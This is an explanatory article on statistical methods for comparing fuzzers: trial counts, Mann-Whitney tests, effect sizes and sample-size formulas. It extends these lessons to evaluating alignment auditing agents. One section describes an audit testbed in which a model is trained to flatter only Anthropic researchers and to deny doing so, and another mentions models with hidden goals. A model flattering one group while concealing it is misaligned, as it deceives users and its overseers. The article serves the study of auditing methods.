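# Statistical rigor in benchmarking fuzzers, and what it implies for evaluating alignment auditing agents

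## What are fuzzers and auditing agents, and what does it mean to say that one is better?

A fuzzer is a program that searches other software for bugs by running it on large numbers of partly random inputs. Fuzzing has found many security holes in real software, although it looks naive next to techniques that reason about a program's code. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) notes that the four leading security conferences published 23 papers on fuzzing in 2021 alone. A typical paper presents a new fuzzer and reports that it beats an older one.

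An alignment auditing agent is an AI system that autonomously investigates another AI model and reports unwanted behavior or hidden goals. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three that they built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, partly because human auditors may not keep up with the number of models that need checking. Developers of such agents also want to know whether a new one is better than what existed before. Fuzzing researchers have far more experience making such claims about their own tools, including mistaken ones.

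### How a fuzzer works

Most modern fuzzers share one basic loop, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out as a short piece of pseudocode. The user supplies some seed inputs, which are usually files of the kind that the target program (the program under test) normally reads. For a graphics library, a handful of small image files would do. An empty file also works. The fuzzer then repeats four steps:

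1. Choose an input from the queue, which at the start holds only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for instance by flipping a bit, replacing a number with −1 or the largest possible integer, deleting a chunk, or joining two inputs together.
3. Run the target program on the result and record what happens.
4. If something interesting happened, add the new input to the queue, so that later rounds can mutate it further.

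The loop ends when the fuzzer reaches some goal, such as a first crash, or when it hits the time limit.

"Interesting" usually means new code coverage: the input ran some part of the program that no earlier input had run. The documentation for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compilers, shows why this matters with a toy example, a function that crashes on purpose if its input begins with the three characters "HI!". There are about 16.8 million possible three-byte strings, so blind guessing would take a very long time. But an input that begins with H passes the first check and reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it. Eventually a mutation of that input begins with HI, which opens another branch. In the sample run, which starts without any seeds, the number of covered code locations rises from 2 to 6 within the first 1,696 inputs, and the crash follows soon after.

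A crash occurs when the target program stops abnormally on some input, while a bug is a mistake in the code that can cause crashes. If a programmer sets aside too little memory for a name, any name that is too long may crash the program, and a fuzzer can collect thousands of such names without finding a second bug. Klees and colleagues treat two crashing inputs as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes, though they concede that what counts as a distinct bug is partly subjective. Some bugs also cause no crash. Reading past the end of a list, for example, crashes the program only if the read lands in forbidden memory, so testers often build the target program with extra checks that report such errors.

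One complete run of one fuzzer on one target program for a fixed time is a trial. A common length is 24 hours.

Three tools come up in most comparisons. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is a coverage-guided fuzzer that was long the standard baseline, used in 14 of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed. AFL++ is its maintained successor, which Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues developed from a copy of AFL after the original had gone 18 months without maintenance (*AFL++*, 2020). LibFuzzer runs inside the same process as the code it tests and repeatedly calls one chosen function. Its original developers have moved on to another fuzzer, but the LLVM project still promises to fix important bugs.

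### How an auditing agent works

For one audit in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while behaving normally with everyone else. They also trained it not to admit this. The auditing agent, itself a language model, is instructed to find the hidden behavior and can chat with the target model. It keeps a log of observations and hypotheses. Ordinary chat rarely reveals the behavior, because the agent has no reason to mention Anthropic.

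In some runs the agent also has a tool that makes the target model write the *user's* side of a conversation. The invented users keep introducing themselves as Anthropic researchers because of the target's training. The agent follows up by posing as people from different AI companies, and sees that only one group gets constant praise. At the end it lists up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a second AI model, called the judge model, decides whether any of them is right.

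Much like a fuzzer, an auditing agent tries something, looks at the response, and follows up on whatever looks promising. But a fuzzer produces an input that anyone can rerun to see the same crash, while an auditing agent produces a hypothesis in ordinary language, and someone has to judge whether it is correct.

### Why a single run is weak evidence

Both tools search partly at random, and they search for faults whose total number nobody normally knows.

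Because the total number of bugs in a program is unknown, a fuzzer that runs for a week and finds nothing may be a poor fuzzer, or the program may have few bugs left to find. The same is true of an audit that finds nothing. Bricken and colleagues name this as one of the two main difficulties of auditing, and put it as the question "Did our audit catch everything?" Researchers can get around it by using test subjects with known faults, such as old programs whose bugs have since been fixed or models with a deliberately implanted behavior, but then they have to ask whether those faults resemble the ones that matter.

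Randomness is the more immediate problem. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) imagine someone who feeds random tests to a program until it first fails. Three experiments take 24, 2 and 274 tests. The average is 100, which is not close to any of the three results. Variation this large is normal. If each test has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the failure, the average wait is 100 tests, but half of all experiments finish within 69, and the most likely number of tests is one.

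Auditing agents vary in much the same way, since language models normally choose their words partly by chance. In one setting, the basic agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified an implanted hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Judged on a single run, the agent would have looked either excellent or useless at this task. The investigator agent of Bricken and colleagues found a model's hidden goal, its main test, in 13% of runs. At that rate, five independent runs will all fail about half the time. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the behavior. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) used an automated auditor to reproduce four steps of an incident of AI misbehavior, and some steps took far more attempts than others.

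So "A is better than B" is a claim about what A would tend to find compared with B over many runs, not just one, on some class of programs or models under stated conditions.

### Five choices behind every comparison

To support such a claim, a researcher has to settle five things. Klees and colleagues list them for fuzzers, and they apply to auditing agents with little change.

| Choice | For fuzzers | For auditing agents |
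|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An established fuzzer, or the new one without its new feature | An existing agent, or the new one without its new tool |
| Test subjects | Target programs | Target models |
| Measure | Bugs found, or a stand-in such as code coverage | Share of audits that reach the right answer |
| Settings | Seed inputs, time limit | Instructions, length of the audit, number of guesses allowed |
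| Runs and statistics | Many trials per program, and a statistical test | Many audits per model, and a statistical test |

Researchers can mislead themselves with each choice, even when acting in good faith. A weak baseline makes any new tool look good, and a short time limit favors a tool that starts fast. In 2018, Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing evaluations and found some problem of this kind in every one.

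### The statistics, with one small example

Suppose we run two fuzzers for five trials each on the same program. Fuzzer A finds 4, 7, 8, 10 and 11 bugs, an average of 8. Fuzzer B finds 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, an average of 5. A may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

The Mann-Whitney U test uses only the rank order of the results. It compares every trial of A with every trial of B, which makes 25 pairings, and counts how often A wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Here A wins 20, so U = 20. Dividing U by the number of pairings gives the effect size Â12 = 20/25 = 0.80, which estimates the probability that a random run of A beats a random run of B. A value of 0.5 means that neither tool is more likely to win.

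Calculating a p-value starts with the assumption that the two fuzzers do not differ (the null hypothesis). The labels A and B are then arbitrary. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten results A and the other five B, and in 38 of them either group wins at least 20 pairings. The p-value is therefore 38/252, or about 0.15. This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the fuzzers were equal, but people often misread it as the probability that they are equal. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result is not significant.

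That does not show that the fuzzers are equally good, because the experiment has low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a difference that exists. With five trials per fuzzer, A would have to win at least 23 of the 25 pairings to get p below 0.05, and a fuzzer with a true win rate of 80% will fall short more than half the time. With ten trials each and the same Â12 of 0.80, p would drop to about 0.02. Fiel Peres's *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* gives a medical example in which the same difference in blood sugar between two groups yields p = 0.278 with 10 people per group and p = 0.014 with 50.

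With enough runs, nearly any comparison also becomes statistically significant, however trivial the gap, because two different algorithms almost never perform exactly alike. Arcuri and Briand therefore want researchers to report an effect size too, and they recommend Â12 for tools like these. Vargha and Delaney (2000) developed this measure from an earlier index of the same kind in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*. By convention, 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. Wolff and colleagues compared AFL with libFuzzer on one program, using one collection of seeds, and got 0.85 in AFL's favor.

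The labels deserve some caution. Fiel Peres calls them heuristics, and Â12 measures only how often A wins, not by how much. A fuzzer that finds exactly one more bug than its rival in every comparison gets 1, the maximum score.

A confidence interval puts a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, Â12 is 0.54, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.59. The interval includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with no difference. It also rules out a large advantage for either side, which a p-value alone would not.

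One reason to compare ranks rather than averages is that the t-test, the usual test for averages, assumes that results follow a bell curve, and the results of random searches are often badly lopsided. The choice also depends on what one wants to measure. Suppose A finds 5 bugs in every trial, while B finds 4 in nine trials out of ten and 30 in the tenth. B has the higher average, 6.6 against 5, but A wins 90% of the pairings. Someone with time for a single run should probably prefer A, while someone who can run ten at once and pool the findings may well prefer B. Klees and colleagues follow Arcuri and Briand in recommending the U test, though they say they do not know whether methods based on reshuffling or resampling the data would be more appropriate. Where each run simply succeeds or fails, as in most audits, Arcuri and Briand suggest Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates.

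They also don't insist on the 0.05 threshold, at least for people who just have to pick a tool. If two fuzzers take the same resources to run, it makes sense to choose the one that performed better, even at p = 0.06. The threshold matters more for a published claim of progress, because other researchers will build on it. But if all the trials ran on one program, even a tiny p-value is evidence only that fuzzer A beats fuzzer B on that program, with those seeds and that time limit.

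## What was wrong with published fuzzer comparisons, and has practice improved?

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018, 25 of them since 2016. They started from ten influential papers, followed the citations to and from those papers, and ran a keyword search to check that they had not missed much.

In 17 of the 32 papers the authors did not mention how many trials they had run, and Klees and colleagues concluded from context that each had run just one. The experiments described below show that two long runs of the same fuzzer can end up with very different results, even though a fuzzer makes so many random choices in a day that good and bad luck might be expected to cancel out.

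For the other 15 papers, the authors ran several trials, between 3 and 100 where they gave a clear number. In 12, they compared averages without reporting how much the trials varied. In the remaining three, they gave confidence intervals but left readers to judge by eye whether the fuzzers differed. Apparently no one ran a statistical test.

Time limits generally ranged from one hour to several weeks, and most authors gave no reason for their choice. Ten papers used 24 hours and seven used five or six. Authors who tested on LAVA, a set of programs with artificially inserted bugs, tended to stop after five hours, possibly because LAVA's creators had.

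None of this proves that any paper's conclusion about which fuzzer was better is wrong, since a researcher who runs each fuzzer once may still get the right answer. Klees and colleagues therefore used more than 50,000 CPU hours to test how easily such shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

### AFL against AFLFast

Their test case was AFLFast, a modified version of AFL that selects inputs from its queue differently. It was a recent advance with public code, and they could rerun its developers' original experiments. By then, AFL had incorporated some of AFLFast's ideas, but this matters little because the aim was to test ways of comparing fuzzers rather than to rank these two.

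They used five target programs. Three of them (nm, objdump and cxxfilt) are small tools for inspecting compiled code, gif2png converts images, and FFmpeg processes video. Each trial lasted 24 hours, and there were generally at least 30 trials for each combination of fuzzer, program and seeds. They counted the crashes that AFL classes as unique, a measure that greatly overstates the number of bugs. With an empty file as the only seed, the medians after 24 hours were as follows:

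| Program | AFL | AFLFast | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 448 | 1,239 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| objdump | 6.5 | 29 | below 0.001 |
| cxxfilt | 540.5 | 1,400 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| gif2png | 39 | 51 | above 0.05 |
| FFmpeg | 382.5 | 369.5 | 0.379 |

At 30 trials each, this one table takes 7,200 hours of processor time, which helps to explain why researchers economize.

On nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found about 800. A researcher with only those two runs would have reported that AFL was 50% better, but AFLFast's median crash count was almost three times AFL's.

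That pair of runs was an unlucky draw, though. With about 30 trials each, a p-value below 10⁻¹³ is possible only if AFLFast wins the great majority of pairings, so most single-run comparisons on nm would have favored the better fuzzer. Such comparisons become less reliable as the gap between fuzzers shrinks. Leaving ties aside, the chance that one pair of runs favors the wrong fuzzer is 1 − Â12, which is 29% even when Â12 is 0.71, the conventional threshold for a large effect. On FFmpeg, the result of a single pair must be close to a coin toss. AFL's best run there found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst about 150, but comparing AFL's worst run with AFLFast's best would have led to the opposite conclusion.

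Averaging over several trials reduces the problem but does not remove it. On gif2png, AFLFast's median was 12 crashes higher than AFL's, an advantage of 31%, but the difference was not statistically significant (U test, p > 0.05), even with thirty 24-hour trials. On FFmpeg, a gap of about the same size favored AFL and was also not significant.

The time limit can matter more than the number of trials. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm with three sampled files as seeds. After 6 hours no AFL run had found any crash, while AFLFast's median was 4. After 24 hours AFL had 14 and AFLFast had 8. (The paper's introduction swaps the two fuzzers, but the detailed results are clear.) Both differences are highly significant (p < 10⁻¹³ at 6 hours and p ≈ 0.0001 at 24 hours). So a researcher could run 30 trials of 6 hours each, apply the right test, get a very small p-value, and still reach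 a conclusion that is wrong for anyone who runs the fuzzer for a day.

Results change so much over time partly because bugs often cluster in certain parts of a program, and a fuzzer finds none of them until it gets there. After 13 hours on gif2png, AFL's median was still zero crashes, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. By the end of the day, AFL had mostly caught up. By contrast, Skyfire, a tool that generates seeds, needed several days before its advantage over AFL became clear.

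Klees and colleagues recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting the results over time, because the plot of a longer run also shows the result at six hours. There is nothing special about 24 hours, and a developer who fuzzes overnight may reasonably care most about the first eight. Klees and colleagues also consider summarizing performance by the area under the curve of crashes against time, which rewards early finds. A fuzzer that finds one crash per second for five seconds scores 12.5, while one that finds all five in the last second scores 2.5. But a fuzzer that finds ten crashes in the last second scores only 5, which seems wrong if the goal is to find crashes. They therefore do not treat the area as a substitute for the plot.

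Klees and colleagues compared one pair of fuzzers on five programs, which they do not claim are representative. They also concede that the results might vary less from run to run if one counted bugs instead of crashes, though smaller differences would then take more trials to detect. The experiment is good evidence that common shortcuts can produce wrong answers with real tools on real programs, but it gives no estimate of how many of the 32 papers contained wrong answers.

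### Papers published after the warning

Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked whether researchers had taken the advice. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security conferences use for survey papers.) They identified 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, drew 150 at random, and studied each by hand. Set beside the older review, their counts look like this:

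| Share of papers with ... | Klees and colleagues: 32 papers, 2012–2018 | Schloegel and colleagues: 150 papers, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No stated number of trials | 53% | 14% |
| Ten or more trials | 28% | at most 31% |
| A statistical test | apparently none | 37% |
| Some measure of uncertainty | 9% | 27% |
| At least one 24-hour experiment | 31% | 56% |
| No shared benchmark | 75% | 61% |

The comparison is rough because Klees and colleagues followed citations from influential papers, while Schloegel and colleagues sampled at random from top conferences. Also, about a fifth of the newer papers date from 2018 and 2019, when many authors would have finished their experiments before the advice appeared.

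Still, practice has clearly improved in some respects. Authors now usually state the number of trials, and more than half of the papers include a 24-hour experiment. A large minority of papers now use statistical tests, which apparently none did before.

The row on ten trials is disappointing, because the share of papers that reach ten has hardly changed. Ten is the minimum that Schloegel and colleagues consider ideal. Of the 150 papers they reviewed, 83 had fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment and another 21 did not give the number, so at most 46 used ten or more throughout. In the older review, 9 out of 32 did. Many researchers who would once have run a single trial probably now run three or five. Klees and colleagues had asked for "sufficiently many" trials without naming a minimum, and researchers have interpreted this as anything from 3 to 20.

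The statistical tests often add little. Authors ran a U test in 55 papers, but in 22 of these they had five trials or fewer. With three trials per fuzzer, the test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, however far apart the results are. Of all the papers, 63% have no statistical test, 73% give no measure of uncertainty such as a standard deviation, and 88% give no effect size. A reader of a typical paper in the sample therefore sees an average for each fuzzer but cannot tell whether the fuzzers would rank in the same order on a rerun.

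The use of shared benchmarks seems to have declined. Of the 31 sampled papers from 2018 and 2019, 12 (39%) used none, compared with 24 of the 31 from 2023 (77%). This is partly because researchers lost faith in LAVA-M, whose artificial bugs are easy to find and do not resemble real ones. LAVA-M appeared in 10 of the 22 papers from 2019 but only 2 from 2023. FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, partly replaced it, appearing in 8 papers from 2022 but only 2 from 2023. The yearly samples are small, and some of the newer fuzzers may be for specialized systems that no benchmark covers.

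Most authors choose their own programs instead. Schloegel and colleagues counted 753 target programs across the 150 papers, and 576 of those programs appeared in only one paper. If one group reports that its fuzzer beats AFL by 10% on one set of programs, and another group reports 15% on a different set, readers can't tell which new fuzzer is better.

Schloegel and colleagues stress that there can be good reasons to depart from the guidelines, but authors rarely discuss them. Only 20% of the papers have a section on threats to validity, where authors would normally explain what might be wrong with their results. In half of the papers, the authors do not disclose which seeds they used.

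Code sharing is better. Of the 289 papers, 74% come with published code, so others can at least try to repeat the experiments. Two of the conferences also offer to have independent reviewers reproduce a paper's results, but only 16 of 57 eligible papers had their results reproduced this way.

No survey seems to have repeated these counts for papers published since, but some individual papers follow the advice. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026), on seed selection, ran each experiment ten times for at least 24 hours, on eight real programs and against seven baselines. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025), on fuzzers for web services, also ran ten repetitions, on 56 open-source services, and used the U test and Â12. Both papers discuss threats to validity. But two careful papers do not show what is typical, and ten trials is the lower end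 of what Schloegel and colleagues recommend.

A more unusual development is the registered report, in which researchers publish their plan before they have results, so that the results cannot influence the choice of method. Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) used this format in *The Things That Count*, a study of how fuzzing researchers measure code coverage. They plan to assess what their findings imply for trust in earlier evaluations.

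### Counting newly found vulnerabilities

Many authors also support a new fuzzer by listing the security holes it finds in current software, which needs no statistics. They usually count CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A CVE looks like independent confirmation that a fuzzer found something real and important. Authors claimed at least one CVE in 59 of the 150 papers, and 662 in total.

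Schloegel and colleagues took 35 of these papers at random and looked up all 339 CVEs that their authors claimed. They found the following:

| Status | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged by the software's developers | 145 | 43% |
| Reserved, with details not yet public | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the developers | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

The 43% is a minimum, because some of the reserved entries may describe real bugs. Of the 251 entries with public details, the developers acknowledged 58%. If every reserved entry were valid, the overall figure would be 69%.

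The invalid entries were mostly duplicates or reports of behavior that the developers did not consider a bug. Authors had obtained some of the ignored entries for software that hardly anyone used or that its developers had abandoned years earlier. In other cases the developers may have had a different view of what counts as a security problem. They tended to ignore memory leaks in programs such as assemblers, which run briefly on a programmer's own machine and are not exposed to attackers.

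Some individual cases are worse than the averages suggest. MemLock, which presents a fuzzer that looks for programs running out of memory, reported 26 CVEs. Six of them refer to a single bug in a small JavaScript engine called mjs, and the maintainers of mjs never acknowledged it. SoFi, which presents a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, claimed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of modern browsers. The browser developers rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. In 18 of the 35 papers, however, the developers of the tested software had fixed every CVE listed.

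Schloegel and colleagues blame the incentives. Reviewers seem to expect evidence of real-world impact, so authors try to collect as many CVEs as they can, which raises expectations for the next paper. This search for CVEs also takes up maintainers' time, and one maintainer complained of "fuzzer fake CVEs".

Even a list of confirmed new bugs is weak evidence that one fuzzer beats another. Perhaps nobody had fuzzed those programs before, and AFL would have found the same bugs quickly. To rule this out, researchers have to run the baseline on the same versions of the same programs for the same time. Similarly, before a list of new misbehaviors in released AI models can show that one auditing agent is better than an older one, someone independent has to confirm each finding and merge the duplicates, and the older agent has to have the same chance to find them.

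### Did the reported gains add up?

If many published improvements were real and general, a fuzzer that kept adopting the best of them should have improved steadily. AFL++ is close to such a fuzzer. Fioraldi and colleagues created it to bring published techniques into one tool, where researchers can compare and combine them.

Another survey paper, *SoK* (2026), reports an experiment measuring how the code coverage of the fuzzer AFL++ had changed over the years and what its features contributed. The experiment used 645,000 hours of processor time, about 13 times as much as Klees and colleagues used and enough for nearly 27,000 day-long trials on one processor core each. Some techniques brought isolated gains, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The researchers saw the same pattern in LibAFL, a toolkit for building fuzzers, and in Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript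 engines.

Schiller's doctoral dissertation, *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, appears to describe the same work. The comparison covers AFL++ versions spanning six years, during which performance did not improve consistently and in some cases got worse.

According to its changelog, AFL++ became 5–10% slower after its developers switched to a different system function for reading the clock, which should have been about three times faster. They never found the reason, but they fixed the slowdown in version 4.21c. In the same version they introduced a new way of choosing inputs from the queue, which they say noticeably improved coverage. A researcher who compared two releases would see only the net effect of all such changes, which is why the tests of individual features matter.

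The plateau in AFL++ may mean that the published techniques failed, or only that AFL++ never adopted them. The 2026 *SoK* also surveyed 405 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 60 that extend AFL or AFL++. Few of these extensions made it into AFL++, mainly because their results could not be reproduced, they relied on complicated outside software, or they had limited practical benefit. The first and third reasons suggest that the gains were small or illusory. But a technique that depends on awkward software may work well and still never reach AFL++, and in that case the plateau is not evidence against it. The other 345 papers do not extend AFL or AFL++, and many of them may concern systems that AFL++ was never meant to test.

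The plateau could have other causes besides a lack of progress in fuzzing research. The experiment measured code coverage, which is only a proxy for finding bugs, so a version that found more bugs in the same code would show no improvement. And if a fuzzer already reaches nearly all of a program's reachable code, later versions can't increase coverage much.

The starting point also matters, because fuzzers may already have improved greatly on the original AFL by the time of the earliest AFL++ versions. FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024) gives each fuzzer a coverage score, where 100 would mean the best median result on every program. AFL scored 21, AFLFast 33, AFL++ 89, libFuzzer 94 and LibAFL 95. These scores come from an unfinished experiment and may be unreliable. AFL and AFLFast have the same average rank, so a few programs may account for much of the gap in their scores. Still,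 the order is consistent with the view that AFL++ is a large improvement on AFL and that the best fuzzers are now close together.

So the plateau is fairly strong evidence about the coverage AFL++ users got from six years of updates, and weaker evidence about fuzzing techniques in general. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that most gains in published papers were large, general and easy to combine.

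Some simple ideas may also have received too little attention. In 2018 Klees and colleagues noticed that no single run on cxxfilt found all the bugs that their runs found together. They suggested that a fuzzer might do better if it occasionally discarded part of its progress and restarted from the original seeds, as programs for solving logic problems already did. Schiller tested periodic restarts as a remedy for a side effect of keeping only inputs that look new, and found that they improved both exploration and bug discovery.

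## How many runs does it take to tell two fuzzers apart?

Klees and colleagues generally ran 30 trials, Schloegel and colleagues ask for at least ten, and FuzzBench normally runs 20. These numbers are conventions, but the number a comparison needs depends on how much a fuzzer's results vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* and calculated how many runs are needed to detect a difference despite it.

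### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A fuzzer chooses and mutates inputs with a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that turns a starting number into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The starting number is also called a seed, but it is unrelated to the seed inputs. The same starting number always gives the same sequence, and both AFL++ and libFuzzer let users set it, but two runs with the same starting number may still differ.

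Two runs of a fuzzer with the same random seed are not identical, and one reason is timing. AFL and its descendants spend more effort on inputs that the target program processes quickly. The measured speed of an input depends slightly on the processor's temperature, the contents of its cache and whatever else the computer is doing. If an input takes a little longer in one run, the fuzzer may mutate it fewer times before moving on. From then on it applies the same random numbers to different inputs, and the two runs diverge. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a chaotic system, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones.

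The target program can also behave differently on the same input. AFL++ reports a "stability" figure to warn users about this. The figure was 100% for Bloaty, a tool that analyzes compiled programs, but runs with the same starting number still generated different lists of inputs after a few seconds. A tedious manual search traced the difference to occasional failures of futex, a system call that programs use to coordinate their threads. These failures sent Bloaty down a slightly different internal path without changing its visible behavior. As a result, AFL++ detected new coverage and kept an input in some runs but discarded the same input in others. The stability figure did not reflect this because AFL++ calculates it only from the inputs it has saved, not all those it has tried.

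To find out how much of the noise comes from the computer alone, Zhang and colleagues modified AFL++ so that it never ran any target code. They measured throughput, the number of inputs the fuzzer processes. In 100 runs of 23 hours each on their own server, throughput ranged from 536 to 587 million inputs, with a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1.78%. On Google's cloud, the CV was 3.57%.

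Real programs produced far more variation. The team tested 20 of them on the cloud, once with the usual settings and once with a fixed starting number and a fixed order for taking inputs from the queue. Five of the programs show the range:

| Program | Inputs run in 23 hours, usual settings (millions) | CV, usual settings | CV, fixed starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| openssl | 1,048–1,319 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
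| zlib | 990–2,022 | 15.5% | 37.2% |
| bloaty | 45–132 | 27.1% | 12.6% |
| lcms | 16–379 | 36.8% | 44.9% |
| sqlite3 | 77–1,606 | 130.3% | 106.8% |

On sqlite3, the fastest run tested about 21 times as many inputs as the slowest. A few extreme runs account for most of that gap, since the middle half of the runs were fairly close together.

Fixing the starting number did not reliably reduce the variation, and on 12 of the 20 programs the CV was higher with it fixed. Programs that AFL++ rated as fully stable were not clearly less variable than the others. With ten programs in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit, but the runs were still far from identical. The cloud does not seem to be the main cause, because when the team repeated the fixed-number runs on its own server, variation fell on three programs and rose on four.

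Even a perfectly repeatable run would show only what each fuzzer does with one sequence of random numbers. A user who used a different random seed might see the opposite result.

Throughput varied much less in the first 15 minutes than after two hours, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that short experiments can reveal smaller differences. That only helps someone who cares about short runs, because a fuzzer's early lead may not last. In Klees and colleagues' experiment on nm, AFLFast was clearly ahead after 6 hours and clearly behind after 24.

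### Nine repeats of the same experiment

Coverage varies less than throughput, because each additional million inputs reaches less new code than the last. By 2025 the team could no longer get coverage reports from FuzzBench, so they used nine experiments from its archive. These experiments, from the spring of 2021, had all run the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. Together they provided 106 to 154 usable trials for each combination of fuzzer and program.

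For most combinations, the CV of coverage was below 10%, and it depended more on the program than on the fuzzer. On openssl it was below 0.1% for AFL, AFLFast, AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer, while on lcms, a color-management library, it ranged from 4% to 29% for the same five.

FuzzBench users commonly rank fuzzers by median coverage over about 20 trials. Zhang and colleagues ranked fuzzers this way for each of the nine experiments and compared the rankings. The fuzzers' ranking stayed the same across all nine for only one program, libpng. One fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another.

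This is less serious than it sounds, because eleven fuzzers form 55 pairs and a single swap is enough to change the ranking. On one program, a parser from systemd, AFL, AFLFast and AFL++ all averaged 640 covered code regions and Honggfuzz averaged 639, so their order there means very little. On curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on May 25, 2021, and lost to it four days later. But their average coverage over all nine experiments was 17,965 and 17,960 regions, which is so close that we should expect them to trade places.

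A researcher normally runs only one such experiment. One who ran it on May 25 would have seen Honggfuzz ahead after 20 trials per fuzzer, more than most published papers use, and might have reported that as a result.

### Why three trials are never enough

A statistical test should prevent this mistake, but with very few trials it cannot detect even a large difference. Schloegel and colleagues give an example in which one fuzzer covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches in three trials and another covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The fuzzers clearly perform differently, but the Mann-Whitney U test gives p = 0.10, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

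A rank-based test uses only the order of the results. With three trials per fuzzer, there are 20 ways to label three of the six results A and the other three B, all equally likely if the fuzzers are equal. In two of these, one fuzzer wins every pairing, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 0.10. A one-sided test, which counts only wins for A, cannot go below 0.05.

With four trials per fuzzer, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and complete separation gives p = 2/70, or 0.029. If A loses one of the 16 pairings, p rises to 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If results are normally distributed and A has a 90% chance of winning any given pairing, four trials each will produce complete separation only about 40% of the time.

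The requirement becomes less extreme as the number of trials grows:

| Trials per fuzzer | Pairings A must win for two-sided p below 0.05 | Smallest significant Â12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | impossible | none |
| 4 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 23 of 25 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 77 of 100 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 273 of 400 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 583 of 900 | 0.65 |

The last column also shows why significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the difference between fuzzers. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 0.64, conventionally a medium effect. With ten trials, A can reach significance only if it wins at least 77% of the pairings. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see the experiments where A got lucky, and will overestimate the gain.

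Schloegel and colleagues recommend permutation tests or bootstrap methods instead of the U test. With only three trials per fuzzer, though, it is better to run more trials than to change the test. A permutation test can use the actual values, but there are still only 20 ways to relabel the results, so the minimum p-value is still 0.10. A bootstrap test, which draws repeatedly from the observed results, can give a smaller p-value, but it treats three results as representative of everything the fuzzer might do. A t-test on the example above gives a p-value below one in a million, but it assumes that the results are normally distributed, and three results per fuzzer are too few to check that.

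Comparing many fuzzers raises the risk of finding differences that don't exist. If 11 equally good fuzzers ran on one program and a researcher tested all 55 pairs at the 5% level, an average of two or three pairs would look different by chance. Schloegel and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether any of the fuzzers differ. Researchers should look for the pairs that differ only if that test finds a difference, and should use a method that corrects for the number of comparisons.

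### A formula for the number of runs

Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs they need. Zhang and colleagues do this with a formula that the statistician G. E. Noether published in 1987.

Suppose fuzzers A and B each run n times, which gives n² pairings of an A run with a B run. Â12 is the share of these pairings that A wins. If the fuzzers are equal, Â12 averages 0.5, and the number of wins has a variance of n²(2n + 1)/12, which is close to n³/6 when n is not too small. Taking the square root and dividing by n² gives the standard deviation of Â12, which is about 1/√(6n). With 20 runs each, it is about 0.09.

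In a one-sided test at the 5% level, A is significantly better if Â12 is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, because only 5% of values on a bell curve fall that far above the mean. We call this threshold z for α, where α is the significance level.

Now suppose that A really is better and beats B with probability p. In repeated experiments Â12 will vary around p, with roughly the same standard deviation as before. For 95% of the experiments to come out significant, p itself has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. Call this second distance z for power. So p − ½ has to equal (z for α + z for power)/√(6n), and solving for n gives

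n = (z for α + z for power)² / (6(p − ½)²).

With both z values at 1.645, this is about 1.80/(p − ½)². For an Â12 of 0.71, conventionally a large effect, n = 1.80/0.21², or about 41 runs per fuzzer. Many researchers accept 80% power and use a two-sided test, which brings the number down:

| True chance that A beats B | 95% power, one-sided | 80% power, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (small effect) | 501 | 363 |
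| 0.64 (medium) | 92 | 67 |
| 0.71 (large) | 41 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 15 |

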